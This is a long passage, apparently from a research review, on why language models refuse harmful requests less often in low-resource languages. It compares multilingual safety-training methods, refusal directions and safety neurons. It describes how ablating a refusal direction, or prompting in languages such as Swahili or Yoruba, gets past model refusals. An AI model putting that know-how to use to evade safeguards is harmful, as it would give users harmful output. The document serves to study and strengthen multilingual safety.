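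Llama-2-Chat also started from that base, and Meta's training lowered the harmful rate by 30 points in Kamba and 40 in Hausa. Meta's safety data probably included little Kamba. Thorough training, probably mostly in English, seems to have lowered the rate in Kamba far more than the team's small amount of translated Kamba data did.

### Seven hundred examples, used in different ways

Later work makes the quality of training look even more important. In *MPO*, Zhao, Hu and colleagues (2025) compared ten ways of training on the same translated data. The group is from Harbin Institute of Technology and universities in Singapore and Australia, and its leader is not the Zhao behind the neuron experiments. They took 100 pairs of answers to harmful English requests, each with one refusal and one harmful answer, and translated them into Chinese, Japanese, Korean, Arabic, Bengali and Swahili. That made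 700 pairs, 100 in each of the seven languages.

Their own method, multilingual reward gap optimization (MPO), uses how strongly a model prefers refusing in English as the target for the other languages. It measures this preference with the reward gap:

reward gap = log P(safe answer) / length of safe answer − log P(harmful answer) / length of harmful answer

Dividing by length matters because harmful answers tend to be longer than refusals, and longer texts are less probable. In Llama-3.1-8B, the reward gap was 1.58 in English, so a token of the safe answer was on average about e^1.58, or 4.9, times as probable as a token of the harmful one. In Swahili, the gap was 0.05, so tokens of the two answers were almost equally probable on average. Languages with smaller gaps generally had fewer refusals.

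MPO then trains the model to reduce two quantities:

loss = (*β* × reward gap in the other language − original reward gap in English)² + ‖ English activation now − English activation before training ‖²

The first term pulls the Bengali or Swahili gap towards the English gap for the same request, with *β* as an adjustable scale. The second keeps the model's processing of English close to what it was, so that the model doesn't lose existing abilities.

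The table shows the percentage of harmful prompts in MultiJail that Llama-3.1-8B didn't meaningfully refuse. Zhao and colleagues count both harmful and irrelevant answers as failures. DPO and ORPO are established methods that train on pairs of better and worse answers.

| Language | Before | Supervised fine-tuning | DPO | ORPO | MPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 14.60 | 12.70 | 6.35 | 9.52 | 2.22 |
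| Chinese | 20.32 | 9.84 | 3.17 | 2.86 | 0.95 |
| Korean | 52.38 | 31.43 | 15.87 | 15.24 | 4.76 |
| Arabic | 16.83 | 8.57 | 2.54 | 1.27 | 1.90 |
| Bengali | 49.52 | 31.75 | 22.86 | 18.73 | 12.38 |
| Swahili | 37.78 | 39.37 | 37.14 | 21.27 | 10.79 |

Supervised fine-tuning and DPO barely changed the failure rate in Swahili, although both used as many Swahili examples as Chinese ones. MPO cut the rate by more than two thirds with the same examples, so the Swahili data was usable and the other methods made poor use of it. This is strong evidence against the idea that adding safety data in a language is enough to make a model safer in it. It also weakens the claim that safety training can't help low-resource languages.

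The choice of test matters here too. On a different set of translated prompts, AdvBench-X, supervised fine-tuning lowered the same model's failure rate in Swahili from 48.56% to 17.27%. Judged by this test alone, the Swahili data seems to solve most of the problem, though it looked useless on the other test.

As Zhao and colleagues added more training examples per language, the gains shrank for every method, and some of the older methods got worse. The older methods' results also varied a lot with translation quality, while MPO's stayed fairly stable.

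To test whether the English target mattered, the researchers replaced it with the model's reward gap in another language. With Swahili's gap as the target, the failure rate in Swahili rose from 37.78% to 81.90%. That gap was only 0.05, so training toward it amounts to teaching the model almost no preference between refusing and helping. But English isn't always the best target. Chinese worked better for Qwen2.5-7B, which its developer trained heavily in both languages.

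MPO didn't close the gap. After training, Llama-3.1-8B still failed on about 12% of Bengali prompts and 2% of English ones. Gemma-2-9B started with a lower average failure rate and improved less, ending at 16.51% in Bengali and 0.63% in English. Qwen2.5-7B did worse than both in low-resource languages, which Zhao and colleagues attribute to its weak Bengali and Swahili. It often gave irrelevant answers, which count as failures here.

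Scores for general knowledge, mathematics and conversation hardly fell, and some rose. When the team removed the term that protects English processing, the average failure rate on MultiJail fell further, from 5.98% to 4.87%, but conversation scores outside English mostly fell too. Self-Defence had a similar trade-off between safety and usefulness.

### Safety training without answers in each language

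If safety data in a language were necessary, a model trained without any shouldn't become much safer in that language. Bu, Liu and colleagues (2026), from the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, the National University of Singapore and Peking University, came close to testing this in *Align Once, Benefit Multilingually*. They used example answers in one language and translated prompts alone in the others, and tested ten languages, including Bengali, Swahili, Urdu, Pashto and Kurdish.

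The method adds a penalty to ordinary safety training when translations of a prompt produce different internal states. At a chosen layer, it takes the activation at the last token of each translation, applies a linear transformation and scales the result to length 1. It puts these vectors in a matrix and computes the matrix's singular values, *σ*₁, *σ*₂ and so on, which show how the vectors are spread across directions. If all the vectors point the same way, *σ*₁ is large and the rest are zero.

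With two languages, the singular values are √(1 + *c*) and √(1 − *c*), where *c* is the cosine of the angle between the vectors and isn't negative. Two translations at right angles give 1 and 1, and two that point the same way give about 1.41 and 0. The penalty for a prompt is:

consistency loss = −log [ e^(*σ*₁/*τ*) / (sum of e^(*σ*/*τ*) over all the singular values) ]

Here *τ* controls how sensitive the penalty is to differences. Training minimizes the usual safety loss plus this penalty, multiplied by a weight, so that what the model learns about refusing in one language carries over to the others.

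Bu and colleagues report that adding a penalty when a model represents translations of the same prompt differently brought all the languages to a level of safety comparable with English. The method had limited effect on general ability, and it also helped in languages that weren't in training. If so, a model doesn't need example refusals in Swahili, even if it helps to see Swahili prompts. The penalty compares only translations of the same prompt, so it would be just as low if the representations of all prompts, harmful or harmless, pointed in one direction. Only the ordinary safety training keeps harmful and harmless prompts apart, so tests on harmless requests in the low-resource languages are especially important for this method.

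An outside comparison suggests the method leaves some failures. *One Anchor for All* (2026) tested it on a version of Gemma that can also read images and found unsafe rates of about 10.6% in two settings. Training a small set of shared neurons on English-only safety data lowered those rates to about 6%.

*Multilingual Safety Alignment via Self-Distillation* (2026) also trains without example answers in each target language. It trained on four languages and tested on ten. Competing methods left safety inadequate in Swahili and Javanese, but the paper's method improved it there too. This agrees with Yang and colleagues' finding that training in English, Chinese and Korean made models safer in several other languages.

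Safety training in English alone is usually a weaker choice than training in more languages. According to *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models* (2026), it doesn't make a model reliably safe in other languages, even against the kinds of harm that the English examples covered. Safety carried over better between related languages, such as Polish and Czech or Portuguese and Spanish, so a developer with no Czech data could get some of the benefit by training on Polish. The paper also recommends checking whether a model answers in the user's language, because a model can have a low rate of unsafe answers even when it replies in the wrong language.

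### Neither sufficient nor strictly necessary

Safety data in a language isn't enough to close the gap. Kamba didn't improve in *The Language Barrier*, and Swahili didn't improve on MultiJail when Zhao and colleagues used supervised fine-tuning or DPO. The model has to know the language well enough to learn from the examples, and the training method has to make good use of them. Even MPO, which did better than its competitors on both counts, left Bengali well behind English. Unequal data alone could still explain that result, because Meta had given Llama-3.1 far more safety training in English before the experiment. But *The Language Barrier* started with a base model that had no such extra training in English, and equal data still produced unequal results.

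Safety data in a language isn't strictly necessary, because refusals can spread from other languages, especially to those the model knows well. Bu and colleagues obtained large improvements without any example answers in the target languages. But data in the language often helps, even for some low-resource languages. Safety in Hausa and Igbo improved much more when the training data included those languages than when the team trained on English alone.

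The data explanation therefore works best for languages that a model already handles competently but in which developers have done little safety training, as was probably the case for Thai in ChatGPT in 2023. It works worst for languages like Kamba, in which a model has trouble understanding the training examples, let alone generalizing from them. It is still uncertain how well the explanation works for languages between these extremes, because these experiments rarely tested harmless requests in the same languages and so can't rule out that the models were refusing those too.

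## Is the shared machinery of refusal English?

Safety training in a few languages can strengthen refusals in others, so a model must use some of the same internal machinery to refuse in all of them. That machinery could be tied to English or independent of any one language. Researchers have looked for it in directions that activations share across languages and in individual neurons.

### What a refusal direction is

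To find a refusal direction, researchers give a model harmful and harmless prompts, record the activation for each one at a chosen layer, and average each group. The direction is the difference between the two averages:

*r* = average activation for harmful prompts − average activation for harmless prompts

Suppose each activation had only two numbers. If the harmful prompts averaged (6, 3) and the harmless ones (2, 3), *r* would be (4, 0), because the groups differ only in the first number. Whatever the groups share, including the language of the prompts, largely cancels out, so researchers can compare directions from different languages.

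The subtraction shows only a correlation. Harmful prompts mention weapons and hacking more often than harmless ones do, so the difference could reflect those topics without influencing refusal. Researchers therefore change the activations and watch what the model does. If it stops refusing when they remove the part of each activation along *r*, and refuses more when they add *r*, then refusal depends on that direction.

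Arditi and colleagues showed in 2024 that a single direction controls refusal of English prompts. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages*, extended the test to other languages. (This LMU Munich team is not the one that made XSafety.) When they removed the English direction from Llama-3.1-8B, its refusals of harmful prompts fell from 99% to 2%. Its score on the MMLU knowledge test fell only from 68.5 to 68.0, so the change had not simply broken the model. Removing another difference vector, taken from elsewhere in the model, left refusals at 100%.

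### Directions from different languages

Wang and colleagues built a dataset called PolyRefuse by translating English prompts into 13 other languages with Google Translate. The 14 languages include German, Chinese, Arabic, Korean and Thai, but Yoruba is the only clearly low-resource one. Each language has 572 harmful test prompts. The models came from four families: Meta's Llama 3, Google's Gemma 2, Alibaba's Qwen2.5, and Yi, from the Chinese company 01.AI. After each answer was translated into English, a classifier called WildGuard labelled it as a refusal or as compliance. The compliance rate is the share of harmful prompts that the model did not refuse, so it can include useless answers.

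Removing the English direction raised compliance sharply in every language where the models normally refused. Even in Yoruba, where Gemma-2-9B already complied with 57% of the prompts, the rate rose to 87%.

This result would be consistent with refusal working through English, so the team also extracted refusal directions from German, Chinese and Thai prompts and tested them in Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B. Removing any one of these directions brought compliance to around 90% or more in nearly all the languages. Directions from Japanese, Korean and Russian also transferred well, but those from Yoruba mostly did not.

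Adding the English direction had the opposite effect, making Gemma-2-9B refuse every harmful prompt in most languages and reducing its compliance in Yoruba from 58% to 28%. German and Thai directions worked about as well. The directions from different languages were also roughly parallel at the layers where they affect refusal most.

The English direction had no clear advantage over the others, which suggests that refusal is not specifically English. But the test could have missed a small advantage, because when one direction already removes nearly all refusals, another can't do much better.

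### Weak separation as the remaining cause

If languages share a refusal direction, something else must explain why models refuse less in some of them. Wang and colleagues argue that models separate harmful from harmless prompts less clearly outside English, so the signal along the shared direction is often too weak to trigger a refusal. They measured this separation with the silhouette score, this time grouping prompts into harmful and harmless. The table shows compliance rates, in percent, before any change to the model, alongside the silhouette scores. A higher score means clearer separation.

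| Language | Llama-3.1-8B complied | Llama-3.1-8B separation | Qwen2.5-7B complied | Qwen2.5-7B separation | Gemma-2-9B complied | Gemma-2-9B separation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 1.9 | 0.50 | 9.6 | 0.39 | 0.4 | 0.31 |
| German | 3.5 | 0.22 | 13.5 | 0.24 | 1.4 | 0.29 |
| Chinese | 11.9 | 0.23 | 14.9 | 0.20 | 3.1 | 0.28 |
| Thai | 10.0 | 0.24 | 21.0 | 0.21 | 4.5 | 0.28 |
| Yoruba | 82.9 | 0.32 | 74.0 | 0.29 | 56.6 | 0.23 |

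English has the clearest separation in all three models, as the explanation requires. But by silhouette score, Llama-3.1-8B separates harmful from harmless prompts better in Yoruba than in German, even though it complied with 82.9% of the harmful prompts in Yoruba and 3.5% in German. Qwen2.5-7B shows the same reversal. The team replies that the harmful Yoruba prompts raise the score because they form a compact group, though that group still lies too near the harmless prompts. If so, the silhouette score is a poor measure of what matters for refusal, and distance along the refusal direction would be a better one.

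Another experiment supports the idea of a weak signal more directly. The team calculated the average difference between the harmful requests a model had answered and those it had refused, then used this difference to shift the answered requests towards the refused ones. In German, Japanese, Korean, Russian, Thai and Chinese, the models now refused at least 75% of the requests they had previously answered, and often all of them. However, the shift moved them towards refused requests, not towards their English versions, so the result is equally compatible with an English route and a neutral space.

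### Belarusian, Bashkir and Tajik

Yoruba is only one low-resource language. *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?*, by Anastasiia Ivanova, also at LMU Munich, adds three more. Belarusian is closely related to Russian, Bashkir is a Turkic language spoken mainly in Russia, and Tajik is a close relative of Farsi written in Cyrillic. Ivanova repeated the procedure on one model, Qwen2.5-14B. The table shows the compliance rate (%) in each language after removing a refusal direction taken from one of four languages.

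| Direction removed | English prompts | Belarusian prompts | Bashkir prompts | Tajik prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.9 | 24.7 | 87.9 | 92.0 |
| English | 99.8 | 99.8 | 97.7 | 99.1 |
| Belarusian | 93.2 | 95.5 | 89.5 | 96.5 |
| Bashkir | 5.9 | 43.9 | 72.2 | 84.6 |
| Tajik | 33.2 | 71.9 | 88.6 | 92.0 |

The raw rates are misleading for Bashkir and Tajik, since the model refused so little in those languages to begin with. Ivanova therefore calculated what share of the remaining refusals each direction removed:

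effect = (compliance after − compliance before) / (100 − compliance before)

By this measure, the English direction removed about 81% of the few refusals the model still produced in Bashkir and 89% of those in Tajik. These refusals must therefore have depended largely on the same direction as the English ones.

The Belarusian direction worked almost as well as the English one on English and Belarusian prompts, with effects of 93% and 94%. It removed 56% of the remaining refusals in Tajik but only 13% in Bashkir, where the change was within the margin of error. Ivanova says the Belarusian direction transfers comparably to the English one, which is fair for three of the four languages.

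Directions from Bashkir and Tajik did much worse. Removing the Bashkir direction left English refusals almost unchanged and raised the refusal rate in Bashkir itself from 12.1% to 27.8%. Ivanova concludes that neither direction reliably changes refusal in any language. This is a little too strong for Tajik, because removing its direction raised compliance from 24.7% to 71.9% in Belarusian and from 4.9% to 33.2% in English. The Tajik direction seems to contain part of the shared refusal signal, mixed with other things.

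The method may explain why Tajik and Bashkir are poor sources. If a model answers about nine in ten harmful Tajik prompts, the average for those prompts contains little refusal. The subtraction then picks up other differences between the groups, such as their topics. So when a direction from Bashkir fails, that is not evidence that the model has a separate mechanism for refusing in Bashkir.

The similarity between languages also depends on the layer. At the layer Ivanova used, the Bashkir direction was almost at right angles to the English one, but the two were more alike several layers later. For Tajik, the best match came somewhat earlier. The standard comparison may therefore miss a refusal signal that exists in both languages at another depth.

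Ivanova classes Belarusian as only partially safety-aligned because the model complied with 24.7% of the harmful prompts. Yet Qwen2.5-7B complied with 23.4% in Korean, and Wang and colleagues counted Korean as safety-aligned and found that its refusal direction transferred well. So the Belarusian result mostly extends the earlier finding to a language with fewer resources. Belarusian may also benefit from its closeness to Russian, in which the model is presumably far more capable.

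Adding the English direction lowered compliance to 1% in Belarusian, 41% in Bashkir and 43% in Tajik. *Latent Space Refusal Anchoring for Low-Resource African Languages* (2026) reports a similar recovery of refusals in Igala, Igbo, Hausa and Yoruba on four models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, using only English activations. But the transfer failed in two ranges of the models' original behaviour, and in one of them it had the opposite effect. MMLU scores dropped by less than 0.35 points, but MMLU doesn't measure whether a model has also started to refuse harmless requests.

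All these results show that English is a good source of refusal for low-resource languages, but it is less clear whether it is the best one. English clearly worked better as a source than Belarusian in Bashkir and Tajik, but the model also knows English much better than Belarusian. Chinese would be a fairer comparison for English in a Qwen model.

### Safety neurons shared with English

In *Who Transfers Safety?* (February 2026), Zhang, Xie and colleagues looked for the shared machinery in individual neurons. They work at Nanjing University of Science and Technology, Harbin Institute of Technology, Nanjing University and the National University of Singapore, and one of them also led the work on MPO.

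They measured a neuron's importance much as in the earlier switch-off experiments, by how much the model's output changes without it, but looked only at the neurons that handle attention, the step in which a model passes information between words. For each language, the team listed the 3% of neurons in each layer that mattered most for 802 harmful requests paired with refusals. They then crossed out those that also ranked in the top 3% for 1,000 ordinary requests. Finally, they kept the neurons that a language had in common with English:

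safety neurons = top 3% for harmful requests, minus top 3% for ordinary requests

shared safety neurons = the language's safety neurons that are also English safety neurons

The shared safety neurons make up less than 0.3% of the total. The study counts the safety neurons each language shares with English but doesn't report what fraction of that language's safety neurons they are. Languages with more shared neurons had lower rates of unsafe responses, and the team concludes that a shortage of shared neurons is the bottleneck for safety outside English.

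The study's counts of safety neurons are hard to reconcile with its overlap figures. Averaged over three models, 94.7% of the neurons important for ordinary requests in English were also important for harmful ones, compared with 91.0% in Bengali. If the lists for ordinary and harmful requests each contain 3% of the neurons, as the definition implies, removing the overlap leaves 5.3% of the harmful-request list in English and 9.0% in Bengali. Bengali should then have more safety neurons than English, but the study reports that less safe languages have fewer.

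Switching neurons off gives firmer evidence, because it tests whether refusals depend on them. The table shows how many percentage points this added to the average unsafe rate on two sets of harmful prompts. Zhang and colleagues averaged the results for the full sets of safety neurons over all the languages, but averaged those for the shared neurons only over the languages other than English.

| Neurons switched off | Qwen3-8B, AdvBench-X | Qwen3-8B, MultiJail | Llama-3.1-8B, AdvBench-X | Llama-3.1-8B, MultiJail |
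|---|---|---|---|---|
| All safety neurons | 25.85 | 32.56 | 36.76 | 36.01 |
| As many random neurons | −0.22 | 2.68 | 1.32 | 2.81 |
| Only those shared with English | 9.46 | 11.85 | 6.35 | 5.66 |
| As many random neurons | 0.26 | 0.95 | 0.03 | 1.38 |

The shared neurons clearly matter for refusal, since switching off random ones did very little. But switching off the shared neurons did much less damage than switching off all the safety neurons. The rise was little more than a third as large in Qwen3-8B and about a sixth as large in Llama-3.1-8B, so the figures don't support Zhang and colleagues' description of the damage as comparable. The shared group is smaller, so each of its neurons may matter more than the average safety neuron. Even so, much of the machinery seems to lie outside the overlap with English, which counts against the team's claim that other languages rely strictly on an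 English core.

The team then trained only the English safety neurons, using harmful requests and refusals in English and their translations into other languages. The table compares the resulting unsafe rates on MultiJail, in percent, with those from two control experiments.

| What the team trained | Training data | Gemma-2-9B | Qwen3-8B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | none | 10.93 | 19.86 | 31.47 |
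| English safety neurons | English only | 23.49 | 21.72 | 10.98 |
| Random neurons | several languages | 5.12 | 19.46 | 13.06 |
| English safety neurons | several languages | 1.59 | 8.75 | 2.22 |

Training the English neurons worked better than training the same number of random ones. A further test left one language at a time out of the training data, and the unsafe rate in that language still fell substantially. When Bengali was left out, Llama-3.1-8B's unsafe rate in Bengali fell from 65.71% to 12.8% on one set of prompts and from 72.88% to 15.23% on the other.

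The result for English-only data is hard to reconcile with a strong English route. If other languages trigger refusal by being mapped into an English space, training the English neurons on English refusals should have helped all of them. It did in Llama-3.1-8B, but Qwen3-8B got slightly worse and Gemma-2-9B's unsafe rate more than doubled. *Who Bridges Safety?*, which studies shared pathways, likewise found that training on high-resource data alone consistently did worse than adding data in other languages. The extra data may have taught the models to convert those languages into English more accurately, which would fit the English route, but neither study tested that.

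The study reports identical unsafe rates on both sets of prompts for Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B after LoRA, a common method of light retraining. Two different models are unlikely to match to two decimal places twice, so at least one pair of numbers was probably copied by mistake.

### Where languages diverge in models that read images

Shi, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Targeted Interpretable Safety Neuron Enhancement for Multilingual Vision-Language Large Models*, found safety neurons in models that take images as well as text. Their group overlaps with the one behind *Who Transfers Safety?*, but they searched a different part of the model, the feed-forward layers, which transform each word's representation after attention has gathered information from the other words.

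In Qwen3-VL-8B, the number of safety neurons rose with depth and peaked around layers 20 to 30. The team compared English and Chinese, as one group, with a group of eight other languages, including Arabic and Spanish. The groups had similar numbers of safety neurons in the early layers, but English and Chinese had more in layers 25 to 35. The team infers that a few middle-to-late layers are responsible for much of the safety gap between languages.

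This timing fits a shared stage in the middle of the model, with languages separating again as it prepares an answer. It doesn't show that the late layers cause the gap, because a model that has already failed to detect harm might use fewer safety neurons afterwards. None of the ten languages is low-resource, and the weaker group includes German, French and Spanish, which most other work counts as high-resource.

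Comparing neurons between pairs of languages is more informative about English. French, Spanish and German shared about 55% to 60% of their safety neurons with one another, while Chinese shared 30% to 40% with the Indo-European languages. German neurons also transferred better than Chinese ones when the team used them to make the model safer in French and Spanish. This pattern would not appear if the model used a single hub equally for all languages. Relatedness evidently matters, so part of the machinery may be common to a language family but not to all languages.

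Shi and colleagues found these neurons while instructing the model to refuse, and the instruction printed in their paper is in English. If they used that instruction with prompts in every language, it may have made the languages look more alike. The training results also suggest that the exact choice of neurons matters less than the team claims. Training their safety neurons cut the average unsafe rate from 30.71% to 6.19% for risks mainly in the image and from 19.57% to 5.47% for risks mainly in the text. Training the same number of random neurons in the same layers cut the rates to 7.66% and 7.34%.

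### The problem with using English as the reference

*Who Transfers Safety?* keeps only neurons that a language shares with English, so every shared neuron it finds is an English neuron by definition. The authors chose this design because they expected English to be the anchor, citing work by Schut and colleagues. The design would produce much the same results even if English had no special role.

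Suppose refusal in every language used the same 100 neurons, and each language also had 50 of its own. Comparing Bengali with English would pick out the shared 100. Switching those off would weaken refusal in Bengali, and training all 150 English safety neurons would strengthen it. But comparing Bengali with Chinese would pick out the same 100, and training the 150 Chinese safety neurons would strengthen Bengali refusal just as much. Someone who ran only the Chinese comparison could conclude that refusal depends on Chinese.

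To tell the two accounts apart, researchers would have to look at safety neurons that Bengali and Chinese share but English lacks. If English is the hub, there should be few of these neurons, and switching them off should have little effect. Researchers could also repeat the training with the Chinese set instead of the English one. Zhang and colleagues compared the English set only with random neurons, which shows that training safety neurons works better than training arbitrary ones, but not whether the English ones work better than another language's.

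The same problem arises with directions. *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages* (2026) scores each language by how much of the English refusal direction it recovers:

share recovered = 100 × (*r* for English · *r* for the language) / (*r* for English · *r* for English)

The dot means multiplying the matching numbers in two lists and adding up the results. If a language's direction is identical to the English one, the score is 100. A score of 50 could mean that the model has the same signal at half the strength, or a partly different signal of equal strength, with its direction at an angle of 60 degrees to the English one.

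This score is a reasonable measure of how far a language departs from English, and English is a sensible baseline because models refuse most reliably in it. But the score doesn't show where the common direction came from, because researchers could also calculate it with Thai as the reference. If the Thai direction were parallel to the English one and half as long, Thai would recover 50% of English and English would recover 200% of Thai.

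Wang and colleagues compared some of their languages each with every other. This method doesn't assume that English is central, but the data still come from English. All the PolyRefuse prompts began as English sentences, and machine translation may keep English phrasing and assumptions that a native speaker would not use. This could make directions from different languages look more alike than they would if people had written the requests in those languages. Zhang and colleagues defend translated data because it keeps the meaning constant. That is a good reason to use it, but a sample of prompts written by native speakers would show how much translation affects the results.

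### English route or neutral space

General interpretability work had left this question open. Schut and colleagues found that English vectors steer a text's topic best, even when the model writes in another language. But refusal directions from German, Chinese and Thai worked about as well as the English one, and the contrast with topic steering is sharpest in Gemma 2. The 27-billion-parameter version passed more words through English than any other model Schut and colleagues tested, so if refusal also went through English, the English direction should have had a clear advantage in that family. Yet in the 9-billion-parameter version, the other languages' directions removed refusal almost completely.

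The two results may not conflict. A model writing about a topic has to choose particular words, and its word choice may favour English in the middle layers. Refusing is one broad decision about the whole reply and may depend less on any language's vocabulary. No one has run both tests on the same layers of the same model, so this is only a possible explanation.

Equal transfer doesn't fully refute the English route. If the early layers have already turned a Thai request into something English-like, a direction calculated from Thai prompts will in effect be the English direction. It should then transfer just as well and run parallel to the one calculated from English prompts. The same objection applies to the averaged concepts of Dumas and colleagues, and to a further experiment in which they took a concept from a German-to-Italian translation prompt and read it out at different layers. That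 concept could have had an English-like form even though the prompt contained no English.

But if every well-known language reaches the English-like state so completely that it yields the same refusal direction, then the English route and the neutral space make the same predictions for those languages. "English" would then describe which vocabulary lies nearest to the shared space, without explaining why a model refuses more in one of these languages than in another. *The Semantic Hub Hypothesis* takes a similar position. It finds the same kind of sharing for inputs other than language, which suggests that the sharing comes from an efficient use of the model's capacity and not from anything about English.

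Models trained heavily on Chinese help separate the effect of English itself from the effect of being the dominant training language. If English itself matters, it should have an advantage in these models too. In Qwen2.5-7B, a direction derived from Chinese removed refusals across languages, and Yang and colleagues found nearly equal unsafe rates in English and Chinese before any extra training. When Zhao and colleagues trained the same model with MPO, Chinese was a better target than English.

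*Activation Steering for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2025) tested LLaDA-8B, whose pretraining text was mainly English, Chinese and code. Most language models write from left to right, but LLaDA fills in masked words over several passes. Refusal directions transferred between English and Chinese, and the model's middle stages looked similar for prompts in both languages. The paper calls the second finding purely descriptive, but together the findings suggest that shared refusal machinery isn't limited to models that write from left to right.

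None of these models was trained mostly on Chinese, so they can't show whether Chinese would completely replace English. Yi is another candidate from a Chinese developer, but Wang and colleagues tested only the English direction on it. The current evidence is that Chinese can serve about as well as English when a developer trains a model thoroughly in both.

On balance, the evidence favours the view that the machinery of refusal can be reached from any language the model knows well and is not specific to English. In a separate experiment, a direction pooled from ten languages reduced refusal more than the English one in two of three models. English may still have an advantage where it dominates the training data, and that advantage would matter most for low-resource languages. So far, the only non-English direction that clearly worked in Tajik was from Belarusian, and it had a smaller effect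 than the English one. Testing a Chinese direction on Bashkir and Tajik in Qwen2.5-14B would show whether the English direction did better in those languages because it is English or because the model knows English so well.

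## Does the model miss the harm, or see it and fail to refuse?

Models use a shared refusal direction across the languages they handle well, but harmful requests in low-resource languages often don't trigger it. The model may fail to detect that these requests are harmful. Or it may detect the harm, in the limited sense that its activations differ reliably between harmful and harmless requests, without that difference leading to a refusal. The user gets an answer either way, so refusal rates alone can't show which failure occurred.

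### Two failures with the same refusal rate

Suppose each request's harmfulness score is its position along the harmfulness direction in the model's activations, and the model refuses when the score is above 5. The table shows invented scores for three harmful and three harmless requests in English, and for the same requests in Swahili under each kind of failure.

| Case | Harmful requests | Harmless requests | Harmful requests refused | AUC |
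|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 7, 8, 9 | 1, 2, 3 | 3 of 3 | 1.00 |
| Swahili, scores too low | 3, 4, 6 | 0, 1, 2 | 1 of 3 | 1.00 |
| Swahili, scores mixed up | 1, 3, 6 | 0, 2, 5 | 1 of 3 | 0.67 |

In both Swahili cases, the model refuses one harmful request and no harmless ones. When the scores are only too low, every harmful request still scores above every harmless one, so lowering the threshold to 2.5 or adding 3 to every score would make the model refuse all the harmful requests and none of the harmless ones. When the scores are mixed up, no threshold separates the harmful requests from the harmless ones. To refuse all three harmful requests, the threshold would have to be below 1, and the model would then refuse two of the three harmless requests as well.

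The last column shows the AUC (area under the curve), which measures how well the scores separate the two groups, whatever the threshold:

AUC = pairs in which the harmful request scores higher / all pairs of one harmful and one harmless request

An AUC of 1 means perfect separation, and random scores would give 0.5. In the mixed-up case, the harmful request scores higher in six of the nine pairs, so the AUC is 0.67.

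If the model's harm scores in a language are only too low, its ability to recognize harm has generalized further than its refusals, as mismatched generalization predicts. A small amount of safety data in that language might then be enough, because it would only need to correct the threshold. If the scores are mixed up, safety data would have to teach the model to recognize harm in that language, and the model may need better pretraining first.

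English-centred processing could make a model miss the harm, or see it and fail to refuse. A conversion error that lowers every request's score by the same amount keeps the requests in the same order, while an error that varies between requests scrambles the order.

### The case for weak recognition

Verma and Bharadwaj (2025), in *The Hidden Space of Safety*, argue that training on human preferences separates harmful from harmless text much better in English than in other languages. They gave seven models 5,000 sentences, half of them toxic, in each of four languages. They then used the silhouette score to measure how well the models' last-layer activations separated the toxic sentences from the harmless ones.

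Preference training raised Llama-2-7B's score from 0.01 to 0.54 in English, but only from 0.14 to 0.30 in Hindi, from 0.05 to 0.28 in German and from 0.002 to 0.09 in Chinese. After training, all seven models separated the two groups best in English. Separation in Hindi fell in four of the six models that Verma and Bharadwaj could measure both before and after training.

A harder test used pairs of sentences in which the harmless version differed from the toxic one by only a word or two. Llama-2 still separated the English pairs, but plots of its Hindi activations showed no clear separation before or after training. If a model's activations hardly distinguish harmful text from nearly identical harmless text, the model has little basis for refusing only the harmful text.

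*Multilingual Safety Alignment via Representation-Space Separability* (2026) extends the argument to low-resource languages. It reports that harmful prompts in these languages lie closer to harmless ones in the model's representation space than they do in English, and that the size of this shortfall in separation correlates strongly with the rate of unsafe responses. Training to reduce the shortfall brought that rate near zero in low-resource languages for Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. Wang and colleagues at LMU Munich had also attributed the remaining refusal gap to poor separation.

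However, the correlation fits both kinds of failure. In the invented example, the average distance between harmful and harmless scores is smaller in both Swahili cases than in English.

Verma and Bharadwaj's measurements also predict refusal poorly. The table compares their silhouette scores for two models with the percentage of harmful prompts the same models refused in a later study, *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures*, by Rashad Aziz, Ikhlasul Akmal Hanif and Fajri Koto of Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence in Abu Dhabi.

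| Language | Llama-3.1-8B separation | Llama-3.1-8B refused | Qwen2.5-7B separation | Qwen2.5-7B refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.32 | 92.7 | 0.32 | 89.5 |
| German | 0.12 | 81.3 | 0.06 | 87.2 |
| Chinese | 0.01 | 82.0 | 0.01 | 81.3 |
| Hindi | 0.23 | 67.0 | 0.10 | 66.3 |

Outside English, both models separated the sentences best in Hindi but refused least often there. They barely separated them in Chinese, yet refused more than 80% of the harmful Chinese prompts. One likely reason for this mismatch is that a toxic sentence, such as an insult, isn't a request, so a model may have no reason to refuse it. The Hindi data may also be unusual, since even before preference training, Llama-3.1 separated Hindi sentences (0.23) far better than English ones (0.03), and it is unlikely to have understood Hindi better. Verma and Bharadwaj didn't test any low-resource languages.

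### Harm scores in 23 languages

Aziz and colleagues tested the two possibilities directly. They extended the PolyRefuse prompts to 23 languages, with 572 harmful and 500 harmless test prompts in each. Ten are high-resource languages, seven medium-resource and six low-resource (Swahili, Amharic, Burmese, Khmer, Sinhala and Yoruba). The table shows refusal rates in percent.

| Model | Harmful, high-resource | Harmful, medium-resource | Harmful, low-resource | Harmless, low-resource |
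|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 85.6 | 74.4 | 28.8 | 13.5 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 94.5 | 92.5 | 70.3 | 10.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 83.5 | 69.8 | 32.5 | 5.9 |
| Average | 87.9 | 78.9 | 43.9 | 9.8 |

In most low-resource languages, the models still refused harmful prompts more often than harmless ones. In Amharic and Yoruba, however, whether a prompt was harmful had almost no bearing on whether Qwen2.5-7B refused it. The model refused 4.4% of harmful and 5.4% of harmless prompts in Amharic, and 43.5% and 39.8% in Yoruba.

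The team then computed one harmfulness direction per model from the ten high-resource languages combined, using the layer where removing the direction reduced refusal most. This removal cut refusal rates in those languages to nearly zero in Qwen and below 15% in the other two models, so those refusals depended on the direction.

Scores along this direction also separated harmful from harmless prompts in the other languages. The AUC was above 0.85 in most of them and well above chance in the weakest. Several languages had a high AUC but a low refusal rate. In all three models, harmful prompts scored lower on average in low-resource languages than in high-resource ones. This matches the invented example where the scores are too low but still in the right order.

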